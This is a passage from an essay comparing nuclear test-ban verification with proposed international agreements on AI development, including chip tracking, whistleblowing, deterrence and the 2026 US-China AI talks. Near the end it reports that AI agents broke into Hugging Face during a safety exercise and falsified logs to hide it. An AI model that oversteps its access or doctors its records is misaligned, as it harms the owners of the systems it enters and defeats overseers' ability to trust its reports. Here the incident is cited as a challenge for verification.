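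Research can also make an agreement look harder to verify. Latter's theory of decoupling worried American officials for years before anyone knew how difficult it was to build the underground cavity it required. Studies of AI verification will find new ways to cheat. Researchers should test how practical these methods are, and negotiators should agree in advance on how to revise the rules when the evidence changes.

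Good monitoring also did not produce a comprehensive test ban in 1980 or 1999, when the remaining objections came largely from people who wanted to keep testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political support for cooperation, and better sensors will not create that support if it is missing.

### A partial agreement, and what it leaves open

The history of nuclear inspections gives some support to accepting a partial agreement. Baker points out that each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, then covered all the nuclear facilities a country declared, and gained better powers to look for secret ones only in the 1990s. The first treaties on American and Soviet missiles relied on satellites because Moscow still rejected inspectors. Inspections of medium-range missiles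 began in the late 1980s, and inspections of long-range missiles followed. Once governments have experience with a weaker system, they may accept inspections they would have refused at the start.

The test ban is a less encouraging example, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and public pressure for a full ban weakened.

Developers could respond to a partial AI agreement in the same way. If a treaty limited only very large training runs, they could put more money into smaller runs and algorithms that need less computing. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, but acknowledge that a powerful model may not need to run on that scale to be dangerous.

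Scher and colleagues would close part of this gap by restricting dangerous research as well as large training runs. This rule would cover much more but be harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips because algorithms take up so little physical space. Checking what researchers are working on would mean examining their offices, computers and conversations, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Negotiators would face the same choice as Kennedy, between a narrow agreement that needed little inspection and a broad one that the other side might find intolerable.

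A narrow agreement on AI could also speed up the work it leaves out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty only with a promise of vigorous underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. Legislators who feared falling behind in AI might similarly demand more money for whatever an agreement still allowed.

Partial systems can also give false comfort. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued nuclear weapons at secret facilities while IAEA inspectors were checking the declared ones. The agency gained stronger powers only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Baker found that changes the agency could adopt by majority vote spread faster than those each country had to ratify. A partial AI treaty should therefore include a way to lower its limits and widen its inspections without a new treaty each time.

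The order in which an agreement covers activities also matters. An AI agreement that covered the largest training runs and left smaller ones for later would at least start with the work most likely to produce new dangers. One that covered only public products would start with the most visible part, as the 1963 treaty did, and would still allow developers to keep their most capable systems for internal use.

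### Private developers, fast change and the harm from one violation

In 1963 governments owned the bombs and controlled the test sites. Private companies now develop much of the most advanced AI, so a government that signed a treaty would have to make those companies obey it. If inspectors found a banned training run, they would have to work out whether the government had known about it, and whether to blame the company that owned the data centre or a customer renting its chips.

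Companies would have their own objections to inspection. A firm that opened its data centres might worry about losing secrets to competitors as well as to foreign spies. Countries without nuclear weapons had a similar fear about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they thought inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The countries with weapons eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. A leading AI power might have to do the same to persuade others to accept inspection.

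On the other hand, many people work on a large model and could report a violation. The published credits list 1,254 contributors to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models and 287 to OpenAI's GPT-4. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that governments could set up quickly. But whistleblowing may become a weaker safeguard as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to know about a secret project.

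Technical change could also make an AI agreement harder to verify after a ten-year delay, whereas a similar delay in the test ban talks could have made a treaty easier to verify. Seismic instruments could detect smaller tests with every decade. In AI, chips are becoming faster and more plentiful, and algorithms need less computing for the same result, so a banned system becomes easier to build each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

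The largest difference between a test ban and an AI agreement may be the harm from a single violation. Wiesner could argue that one secret nuclear test would not change the balance of power, and Foster was willing to let a few tests go undetected. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. If they are right, an inspection system that allowed one successful violation could fail completely.

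This weakens the argument for relying on deterrence alone. In the invented case, inspecting seven of 100 centres gives a 26 per cent chance of catching a run spread across four. That would deter a government that weighed the odds only if its loss from exposure were at least about 2.9 times its gain from success. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might not be deterred by any penalty, especially if it also expected to become too powerful to punish. Inspectors would then have to find the run early enough for other countries to stop it.

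But a secret superintelligence project, unlike a secret nuclear test, might destroy the country that ran it if that country lost control of the system. A government that believed this would have a reason to obey the treaty even if nobody could catch it cheating, but a rival could not check whether its leaders believed it. McNamara's argument also applies here. Without any agreement, every country could openly attempt what the treaty would force a violator to do in secret. A high risk from one violation is therefore a reason to want strong verification, but also a reason not to reject an imperfect treaty too quickly.

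### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The official talks between the United States and China are much more modest than these proposals. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic consultations in September. After President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American choice of words, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

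The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By the end of September they had not announced when it would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, published by the Russian state agency Sputnik on 11 November 2026, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. If their experts did this in detail, they could start agreeing on what makes a test useful before anyone had to negotiate a number. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 did something similar, although their governments then treated one early design as fixed.

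None of these announcements limits AI development or provides for inspectors. The incident channel would depend on each government reporting its own accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

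Triolo expected that an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, might trigger a warning by breaking into computers in the other country. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they did. Inspectors relying on an operator's records would have to consider that the operator's own AI systems might have altered them.

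Researchers still call for verified limits, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strict controls on chip exports and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead.
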